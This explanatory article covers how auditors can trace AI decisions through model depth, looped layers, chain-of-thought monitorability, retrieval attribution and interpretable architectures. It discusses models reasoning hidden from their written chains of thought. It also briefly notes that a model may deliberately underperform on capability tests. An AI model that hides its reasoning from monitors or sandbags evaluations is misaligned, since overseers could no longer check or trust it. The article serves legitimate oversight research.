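Depth limits how long a hidden chain of steps can be, but it doesn't show whether a model uses those steps, or what for. Some steps can't do any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers in every layer, which adds 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 steps along one path. These operations have no learned parameters and use very little computation, but without them the longest path would be 25% shorter. Redwood Research calls the model's high score a flaw in the definition of depth.

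The measure can also be too low. It rates some text diffusion models as shallow because they pass only tokens from step to step, although Redwood expects their intermediate text to be harder to follow than a normal chain of thought. It barely distinguishes one model with a deep hidden state from a large group of such models that exchange hidden states, even though the group can do far more unwritten computation in total.

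Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that readable values show the computation only at certain points. A chain of thought often explains how the model got from one result to the next, but it doesn't have to. In the loan case, a model could write "debt: 40,000" and then "reject" with nothing readable in between. Its depth would be no greater than that of a model that explained the decision fully, but an auditor would have fewer sentences to edit.

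Another approach estimates how much of the available depth a model uses. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, convert the vector after each layer into a prediction of the next token and look for the layer at which this prediction settles close to the final one. If it settles at layer 70 of 100, the last 30 layers change the prediction little. This is only a proxy, since a layer can compute something that doesn't show up in the prediction until later.

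### Models that run the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces each token. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Its first layers turn the text into vectors e. A middle block R then updates a state s again and again, and the last layers turn the final state into a prediction:

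sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

The middle block has four layers, with two more on each side. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. More loops improved the model's results on reasoning tests, up to about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model uses.

Other looped models repeat their layers only a few times. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra weights, as Sebastian Raschka explains. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents Ouro, which runs all its layers up to four times. Ouro's versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched standard models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping helped a model combine the facts it had but not store more of them.

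These are large gains per parameter, but not necessarily per unit of computation. Four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 10 billion. Looping mainly saves memory, which matters because the model has to fit on expensive chips.

Developers also have reasons to want more depth. Vegesna and Dahal point out that frontier models have stayed at around 100 layers since GPT-3, while other dimensions of scale have grown by orders of magnitude. In their small experiments, deeper models reached the same quality with 1.6 times less training compute at 10²⁰ operations. They project a 3.1-fold saving at 10²⁶, extrapolating across six orders of magnitude.

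### One set of weights, several moments

A standard transformer applies each layer once to each token, while a looped one reuses the same weights in every loop, where they may do different work each time. In the loan case, a component might find Aisha's debt in the first loop and compare it with her income in the second. An auditor who removes the component by editing its weights removes both steps. An activation patch can target one loop, but the component still acts normally in the others.

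Suppose a component adds half of the current value to that value in each of two loops. A starting value of 2 becomes 3 and then 4.5:

| Intervention | Final value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | |
| Remove the component's output in loop 1 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Remove the component's output in loop 2 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Remove its weights, and so its output in both loops | 2 | −2.5 |

The separate effects add up to −3, which is more than the effect of removing the weights, so an auditor can't calculate one kind of result from the other. The auditor has to patch a component in each loop separately to find out when it matters, and has to change the weights to predict what would happen if a developer changed them.

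A full search also takes four times as much computation with two loops. With 60 layers and a 200-token application, patching every layer and position takes 12,000 runs in a standard model and 24,000 with two loops, and each looped run takes twice as much computation.

Some looped models can vary the number of loops. Ouro, for example, learned a rule for stopping early. If changing Anna to Aisha makes the model run three loops instead of two, the edit has changed the amount of computation along with the name. As with expert routing, the auditor can let the number of loops change to measure the total effect, or fix it to measure the direct effect. Geiping and colleagues' model also starts from a state of random noise, so the auditor has to use the same noise in both runs.

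The length of a hidden chain also depends on how the loops of different tokens are connected. Normally, each loop of a new token reads what earlier tokens stored in the same loop, so the number of loops limits the chain's length. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues describe letting loops share space in the key-value cache. The first loop of a new token can then read results from a late loop of the previous token, which may have done the same with the token before it, so a hidden chain can extend through the whole response. With two loops and 1,000 generated tokens, the 60-layer model's depth could grow from 10,320 to about 10 million. An auditor who knows only the number of loops per token would miss this increase.

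### Does Ouro reason more faithfully?

Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's hidden reasoning is more closely connected to its answers than a written chain of thought is. They tested models on whether two Quora questions had the same meaning, which is often a matter of judgement. With a standard model that reasons in words, a simple probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests that the written reasoning often justified a decision the model had already made. Ouro's preliminary answers often changed from one loop to the next, so the later loops were still contributing to the decision.

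A stricter test would change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't manipulate the latent reasoning, so they used this weaker test. Their test shows that Ouro's answer wasn't fixed early, but not which considerations changed it. If Ouro's preliminary answer was to approve Aisha after two loops and its answer after four was to reject her, the auditor would know when the decision changed, but not whether her name or her debt was responsible. The auditor could find out by changing the name in the application, whatever the model's architecture. Activation patching could then trace the name's influence from loop to loop, although the results would be harder to interpret than an edited sentence.

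### How long a task can a model do in its head?

Depth only describes what an architecture allows, so researchers also test what models can do without a chain of thought, which they call no-CoT capability. One way to express it is as a time horizon. The researcher collects tasks that take people different lengths of time, makes the model answer each one immediately, and fits a curve to the results:

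probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success declines as t grows, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 20 minutes and β = 1, the model would solve 88% of five-minute tasks and 12% of 80-minute tasks.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) applied this method to easy maths problems. He had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long the median participant in a US high-school maths competition would need, rather than timing people. If those estimates are off by some factor, the horizon is off by the same factor, but the error matters less when comparing models tested on the same problems.

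Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) estimated such horizons for frontier models in *Think Fast*. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which it describes as a significant acceleration since *Think Fast*. The range is wide partly because Astra solved nearly every task in some of the existing test sets. Those sets therefore have no task length at which its success rate falls to half, and better estimates will need longer tasks.

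A horizon of 20 minutes also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in that time. Astra fails some questions that require several linked facts and would take a person much less than half an hour. Whether a model can make a loan decision without writing therefore depends on the kind of thinking involved. An auditor should test this directly, most simply by having the model decide a few hundred applications with and without written reasoning. If the decisions nearly always match, the model can reach them without writing, and edits to the chain of thought may have little effect.

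Such tests have to get the model to do its best. Redwood Research warns that a model may not try hard when it has to answer at once, or may deliberately underperform. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Fine-tuning the model on similar problems can bring out its full ability, but heavy fine-tuning may teach it something new.

### Why better prediction means less need to write

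A model's no-CoT capability can improve even if its depth stays the same. Developers first train a base model to predict text, and measure its success by perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln P(correct token))

Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity on them is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

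draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently become models with higher no-CoT capability. One plausible reason is that human writing often leaves out the working. A textbook may print "the answer is 360" without the steps, and a base model can predict "360" only by doing the calculation inside the forward pass. Training that lowers perplexity rewards this kind of hidden calculation.

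*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study published on 10 November 2026, examined the wider causes. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like (CoT controllability). Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

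This picture is less optimistic than the one OpenAI gave a year earlier. Its December 2025 paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time hadn't meaningfully reduced monitorability. The findings are compatible because the newer study measured abilities that could make a model harder to monitor, while the older one tested how well monitors worked. A model that can manage without written reasoning may still write it most of the time.

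A model's ability to reason without writing matters for a counterfactual audit. If a model doesn't need its written reasoning, it can recover from an edit to that reasoning without writing the removed point again. This makes an unchanged decision harder to interpret.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra as a looped transformer. Its source was an anonymous person who knew about the model's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the design to that of Geiping and colleagues.

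OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that he didn't deny that the model uses recurrence. Fortune (2026) reported that he and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning monitorable. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that a 2025 paper Pachocki co-wrote asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

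The factor of two rules out anything like a thousand continuous thoughts, provided it covers hidden paths through a whole response and not only the computation of one token. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models if those were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, which Redwood Research considers plausible. At the historical rate, doubling the depth would have taken more than three years.

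In Astra's system card, a safety document published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater general capability and says that recurrent depth and other architectural changes did not cause it. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

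The perplexity results partly support OpenAI's explanation, because they show that a model can learn to do more without writing even if it gets no deeper. Depth alone also can't explain Astra's performance, because GPT-4 could do little in a single pass, and a model at most twice as deep would hardly reach a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

But a small increase in depth could still matter a lot if it comes from looping. To answer a question about the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle, a standard transformer has to identify the state in one layer and look up its border in a later one. If the weights that store the border are in an earlier layer, it can't go back to use them. A looped model can take the intermediate result back to that layer in the next pass, as a whole vector that can hold much more than the single token a written step would provide. "General capability"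 doesn't by itself explain how a model could fit more of these lookups between two tokens. OpenAI's own November study also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning.

The two explanations also overlap. Looping may lower a model's perplexity, and lower perplexity correlates with higher no-CoT capability, so part of the architecture's effect could look like an effect of general capability. To separate them, a developer could train two models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare their no-CoT capability. Comparing them at equal training compute would measure the total effect of looping, and comparing them at equal perplexity would measure what looping adds beyond better prediction. draganover argues that architecture adds something beyond perplexity, but only OpenAI can run this comparison on Astra's design.

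## Do retrieval modules make it easier to trace an answer to its source?

A retrieval module looks up stored material and feeds it to a model while the model is running. If the bank's model retrieves the lending policy before it assesses Aisha's application, an auditor can remove the policy and see whether the decision changes. How much the auditor learns depends on whether the stored material is text and whether the model could have got the same information elsewhere.

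### Three kinds of lookup

In the most common design, a separate network called the retriever turns the search query and each stored document into separate vectors, called embeddings. The software picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's and pastes their text into the prompt. An auditor can then delete, reword or replace a document like any other text in the prompt.

RETRO, a 2022 design from DeepMind, also retrieves text but keeps it out of the prompt. It retrieves chunks similar to the current passage, and the model takes them in through cross-attention (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, *Co-LMLM*, 2026). These extra attention layers take their keys and values from the retrieved chunks. An auditor can delete a chunk without shifting the position of any token in the prompt.

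Memory layers store tables of learned vectors rather than text. In a typical memory layer, the model compares its current internal vector with a set of learned keys and adds the values paired with the best matches. A patch in an earlier layer can therefore change which entries the model uses, just as it can change the choice of experts.

Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) present in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, avoids this by choosing entries from the text alone. At each position, it works as follows:

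1. It replaces each token with a simplified version, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two short phrases.
3. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a number in a given range, converts each phrase into row numbers in several tables.
4. It joins the vectors in those rows into one vector e and computes a key k = W₁e and a value v = W₂e, where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices.
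5. It compares the key with the model's current vector h and adds αv to the model's vectors.

The gate α is a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, norm rescales them, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate tends to open at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and to close when the stored entry doesn't fit the context.

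DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 196 billion memory parameters in two modules, which also look up four-token phrases. Each module has eight tables for each of three phrase lengths, so it reads 24 rows per token. *NGM* (2026) lists LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among models with related designs.

### What an auditor can remove from Engram

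Before running the model, an auditor can calculate which rows a phrase will use. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, changing Anna to Aisha changes the row numbers only at the name and the next three tokens. An internal patch never changes the row numbers, although it can change the gate.

Erasing a row from a table affects every phrase that maps to that row. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, and each table has about 16 million rows, so roughly 600 possible phrases share each row. Most of these never occur in real text, but some do. Setting the gate to zero at one position is safer because it leaves the table unchanged.

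How well this works depends partly on whether the module blends each position's result with those of earlier positions, as the original Engram does. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Qwen's version keeps this step, spaced so that one lookup directly affects the positions three, six and nine tokens later. DeepSeek dropped it because the small performance gain didn't justify the added complexity, so in its version a lookup affects only its own position until a later attention layer moves the information.

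Cheng and colleagues switched off the whole memory in a 27-billion-parameter model. The model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the memory is the main store of factual knowledge. They also warn that switching it off can distort the results, because the model had never run without its memory in training.

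The loss may also occur because the memory helps the model recognise names. Cheng and colleagues cite a standard model that needed about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. With Engram, the vectors in layer 5 resembled those in about layer 12 of a comparable model without it. Without the memory, the model may not recognise a name in time to recall a fact that its other weights still contain. The experiment therefore shows that factual answers depend on the memory, but not that the facts are stored there.

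### When removing a document changes nothing

Suppose the model rejects Aisha's application and writes that the bank's debt limit is 40% of income. The retriever supplied five documents, including the lending policy, which states the limit. The auditor removes the policy, and the model still writes 40%.

The limit may also be in the model's weights, perhaps because the bank fine-tuned the model on its own documents. Another of the five documents may repeat it. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap. Or the model may never have used the policy, in which case the figure came from one of these other sources. Three more tests help to separate the possibilities:

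1. **Remove all five documents.** If the model still writes 40%, it can produce the figure from its weights.
2. **If it doesn't, put the other four back one at a time.** Any document that restores the 40% on its own contains the limit or lets the model work it out.
3. **Restore all five and change the policy's figure to 35%.** If the probability of "40%" falls, the model was using the policy, even though another source agreed with it. If the probability stays the same, the model probably ignored the policy.

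The altered policy may contradict another document, and that contradiction would make the input unusual. The auditor can check whether the contradiction affects the answer by making the same change in every document that states the limit.

### Freeze the retrieved list or search again?

After removing a document, the auditor can keep the rest of the retrieved list or let the retriever search again. Suppose the system retrieves three documents and only one of them, a policy, states the limit, but a staff guide ranked fourth repeats it. If the auditor removes the policy and keeps the other two documents, the model no longer has the limit and its answer changes. A new search would add the staff guide to the list, and the answer would stay the same.

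The frozen list shows what the policy contributed to this answer, given the other documents the model had. The new search shows what the deployed system would do if the bank deleted the policy from its database. An incident investigator usually needs the frozen list, but a bank withdrawing an outdated policy needs the new search because the staff guide could still contain the old limit.

The auditor faces the same choice when editing the application. If the search query contains the applicant's name, changing Anna to Aisha may bring up a memo about fraud that the original search didn't find. As with expert routing, rerunning the search measures the total effect of the name, while keeping the original list of retrieved documents measures its direct effect.

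Some systems also summarise the retrieved documents before the model receives them. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the effect on citations. With one summariser, the summary supported 86% of the citations, but the original passages it was traced back to supported only 12%. When the system instead copied selected sentences word for word, the source supported 43 to 49%. The scores came from an automatic judge that wasn't calibrated against human ratings, so the gap is more informative than the exact values. An auditor has to remove the original document and run the summariser again, because deleting a sentence from the summary doesn't isolate one source.

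### Removing parts at random

Testing documents one at a time misses information that two of them share, and it takes many runs when the context is long. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many parts at once:

1. Keep each sentence of the context with a probability of one half and remove the others.
2. Measure the probability p that the model would give its original answer, without generating a new one.
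3. Repeat this at least 32 times with different random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if absent, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's score. The fitting method sets small weights to zero, which works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

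Random removal can detect information that documents share. Suppose the left side of the formula is 4 if the policy or the staff guide is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both would score 0 in a one-at-a-time test. With random removal, the average is 4 when the policy is present and 2 when it is absent, because the guide is there half the time, so each document scores about 2. The score shrinks as the number of copies grows, to 0.25 each with five copies.

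*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) addresses this by scoring combinations of parts as well as individual parts. The parts it selected influenced the output over 20% more than those chosen by individual scores alone. It needs a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, which took tens of thousands.

Researchers check such scores by using them to predict the effects of new random removals, then comparing the predicted ranking with the actual one. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match) for ContextCite on three models and three sets of tasks. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues with malicious instructions planted in the context, ContextCite gave the planted instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

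The method is harder to apply when the model writes out its reasoning. Suppose the model writes "the limit is 40%" and later "the application fails". When ContextCite scores the later sentence, it leaves the earlier one in place, so removing the policy may have little effect. The auditor has to trace the decision to the earlier sentence, then trace that sentence to the policy. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces conversations with agents in this way. Each step takes 64 forward passes with ContextCite and one with attention weights.

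Attention weights alone don't reliably measure influence, but auditors can calibrate them with real removals. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes, to learn how much weight to give each attention head. Scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of one pass, and the scores were about as accurate as ContextCite's. After about 2,000 answers, the method takes less total computation than running 32 passes for each answer. As with attribution patching, an auditor should confirm important results with real removals.

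Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a guarantee. Their method estimates the effect of removing each part alone, and the number of runs depends on the permitted error ε but not on the length of the context:

number of runs ∝ √(log(1/ε)) / ε

Each run also computes gradients and higher derivatives, so it takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass. The guarantee assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as parts of the context are gradually removed. The only experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, few enough that removing each one directly might have been faster. Because the method estimates the effect of removing one document at a time, even a perfect estimate would miss information that two documents share.

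A low score from any of these methods can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that its content is also in the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with three passages from those texts and three from texts they hadn't trained on. They tried to tell the two kinds of passage apart using scores from four methods, including ContextCite. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores may still accurately reflect the effect of removing a passage, which is small if the model can answer without it, but they can't show where the knowledge came from.

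### Keeping facts out of the weights

A developer can reduce this ambiguity by training a model to look facts up instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced models that query a database as they write. A typical entry is "Geri Halliwell – famous for – Spice Girls". The developer can make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry. On a standard test of forgetting, this worked without reducing the model's other abilities.

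Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked deletions fact by fact in a model with 382 million parameters. For each fact, they ran the model with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. The results depended heavily on what else was in the database:

| Database | Correct with all entries | Correct after deletion |
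|---|---|---|
| Original database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Small test database without duplicates | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Small test database with related entries that give the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

With the last database, the model still gave about two fifths of its correct answers after the researchers deleted the matching entries. For example, when they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the retriever found one for the seat of its government, which also gave Washington, D.C. The software was set to return the closest entry even when the match was poor, which makes such substitutions more likely. With retrieval switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, so nearly all the remaining correct answers came from other entries.

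The weights may still have contained facts. When retrieval was off, the lookup returned "unknown", which may have discouraged the model from answering. Feldman and colleagues instead blocked lookups in their own model, Co-LMLM, so that it had to continue in plain text. Without lookups, its 360-million-parameter version scored 13.5% on PopQA, a test about lesser-known people and things, compared with 46.5% with its database. A standard model trained on the same text scored 16.2%. On the harder SimpleQA test, blocking lookups cut the score from 21.2% to 0.7%. Co-LMLM relies on its database, but on PopQA its weights alone did almost as well as a standard model's.

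Moving facts out of the weights didn't reduce quality in these small models. Co-LMLM predicted text better than the standard model (perplexity of 10.5 versus 14.0) and did about as well on tests of language understanding. The drawbacks are mostly extra preparation and storage. The developer has to mark the facts in the whole training text and build an index, which had 240 million entries for Wikipedia and 2.2 billion with web text added. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the index after fine-tuning, and they haven't tested models anywhere near frontier size.

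*FlexOlmo* (2025) is a mixture-of-experts model in which each data owner trains an expert separately, and the developer combines the experts without training them together. Leaving out an expert removes the contribution of its whole dataset without retraining.

In tests on 31 tasks with models of up to 37 billion parameters, combining the public expert with the others improved performance by an average of 41%. Using the public expert alone would therefore lose roughly 29% of the combined model's performance. An auditor can use FlexOlmo to test whether a dataset matters, but not to remove a single document from it.

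### The retriever also needs auditing

A retriever that uses learned embeddings is itself a neural network. An auditor may see that the lending policy had a similarity score of 0.81 and the fraud memo 0.79, but can't tell from the vectors why. The auditor can change one word in the query and record how the ranking moves. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the main model. Such tests matter because errors often arise in retrieval. Feldman and colleagues examined Co-LMLM's mistakes on PopQA and found that most came from retrieving the wrong entry and few from misusing the right one.

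Making queries readable can reduce a model's performance. Co-LMLM searches with an internal vector, while the earlier limited-memory design writes its query in words that an auditor could read and edit. A 360-million-parameter version of the earlier design scored 5.6% on SimpleQA, compared with 21.2% for Co-LMLM. Part of the gap may come from the earlier design's more rigid database format, but a variant that used free-form questions in words also did worse than Co-LMLM.

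Co-LMLM returns text, and each entry is linked to a source document, so an auditor can read what the model received even if it is unclear why the model retrieved that entry. With Engram, by contrast, the auditor can calculate exactly which rows the phrase "Aisha has" selects, but the rows contain only numbers. Finding out what they contribute requires the same patching experiments as for any other internal vector.

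## How much capability do more auditable designs cost?

Designs that make a model easier to audit can also make it less capable or increase the compute it needs. Researchers measure these effects either by training the auditable design and an ordinary one with the same compute and comparing their performance, or by working out how much more compute the auditable design needs to match the ordinary one.

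These measures can give very different impressions of the same gap. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company Guide Labs found that the prediction loss of ordinary language models falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.06, where C is training compute. If an auditable design follows the same curve at a higher level, then

extra compute = (auditable loss / ordinary loss)^(1/0.06)

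Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 2.50 nats and the auditable one 2.625. The loss is only 5% higher, but the developer needs 2.3 times as much compute to close the gap:

| Higher loss at equal compute | Compute needed for equal loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 4.9 times |
| 32% | about 100 times |

The formula assumes that loss could fall to zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so large models have less room to improve and need even more compute to close the same gap.

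### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from thousands of places. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

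The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. At equal prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check all of them.

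The researchers also used a circuit to predict an error. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the full, unmodified model did make mistakes on long lists. A tested prediction like this is better evidence than a readable diagram.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both for training and for use. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, calls this extra compute a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. One reason for the gap is that scattered nonzero weights don't fit well into the chip units built for dense blocks of numbers. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations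 per second on dense blocks in those units, but only about 60 trillion outside them. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then looked for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

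Another test used sentences about two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders. When both had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, as if they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. An auditor who relied on such a circuit would mispredict the model's choice after a name change that gave both people the same gender.

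Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set the removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, which Drori suspects may give more faithful circuits.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines individual weights instead of searching for circuits. The researchers removed one weight at a time from the full model, and a language model wrote a rule for when that weight mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, including on new text. By their strictest count, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore made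 the effects of these interventions more predictable, although at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation.

### Letting only a few neurons act

A less drastic option is to keep the weights dense but activate only a few neurons for each token. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active affect the output.

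The researchers had a language model describe each neuron and use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss, where guessing would give 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach that loss. It has to compute all 8,192 values to find the top 8, so its MLPs do at least four times as many multiplications as the dense model's.

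Across 35 models, loss depended on width and sparsity in a regular way:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

M is the number of neurons relative to the vector's length, and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, a model with K reduced from 64 to 8 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to reach the same loss. The researchers see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models, but their models used vectors of only 256 numbers.

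Their evidence on interventions is weaker. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", they set a neuron associated with hunger to a strongly negative value. The probability of "eat" fell sharply, while verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. These neurons are never negative in normal operation, so the edit targeted a specific neuron but pushed the model out of distribution. Setting the neuron to zero, or to its value in a matching sentence about someone who isn't hungry, would be a cleaner test.

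Mixture of Wide Experts, which gives each expert separate output coordinates, also made components easier to describe, but its loss was higher.

### Named concepts before the output

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B keeps an ordinary transformer and adds a concept module just before the output. The module splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k combines the vectors of named concepts from a library of more than 33,000, u does the same for unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the residual. The output step is linear, so each concept adds a definite amount to every logit.

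Suppose the concept "high debt" contributes −1.2 to the margin of "approve" over "reject", other named concepts contribute +0.5, unnamed ones +0.4 and the residual +0.1. The margin is −0.2, so the model rejects the application. Removing "high debt" raises the margin to +1.0. The auditor can calculate this exactly without running the model again, but must hold the residual fixed. If the software recalculated the residual as h − k − u, it would absorb the removed concept and the output wouldn't change.

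This makes one intervention exact, but the concept's name may be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The module also doesn't show why "high debt" was active, because the layers before it are still an ordinary transformer. To find out whether the applicant's name played a part, the auditor still has to change Anna to Aisha, though seeing which named concepts changed then helps.

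Pushing a concept into the earlier layers worked less well at first. Guide Labs had a language model score the resulting texts from 0 to 2:

| Pretrained model | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept's vector added internally | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Some less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. Guide Labs concluded that the edits were out of distribution because the model's training had not included inserted concepts. It then ran the same further training on 10 billion tokens twice, once with added training in responding to inserted concepts. The added training raised text quality under intervention from 0.99 to 1.14, while the average score on five capability benchmarks stayed at 52%.

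### What the concept module costs

Guide Labs also trained small models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, C. Loss fell in proportion to C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it. Guide Labs concluded that the module adds a small, fixed offset to the way loss scales, not a growing penalty. But the offset is a difference between exponents, which doesn't mean a fixed difference in loss. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with the module would eventually reach lower loss than those without it.

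A more likely explanation, given in the paper, is that the concept library handicaps the smallest models, which makes the curve look steeper. The library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The experiments therefore suggest that the loss of capability doesn't grow with scale, but they don't establish how large it is.

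The module may also reduce capability only slightly because it barely restricts the model. The three parts add up to the original vector, so no information is lost as long as the residual stays. During training, Guide Labs randomly dropped 10% of the residual, and later 30%, to make the model rely more on concepts. Guide Labs kept the residual because capability fell too much in a test without it. In the finished model, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to the logits, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts.

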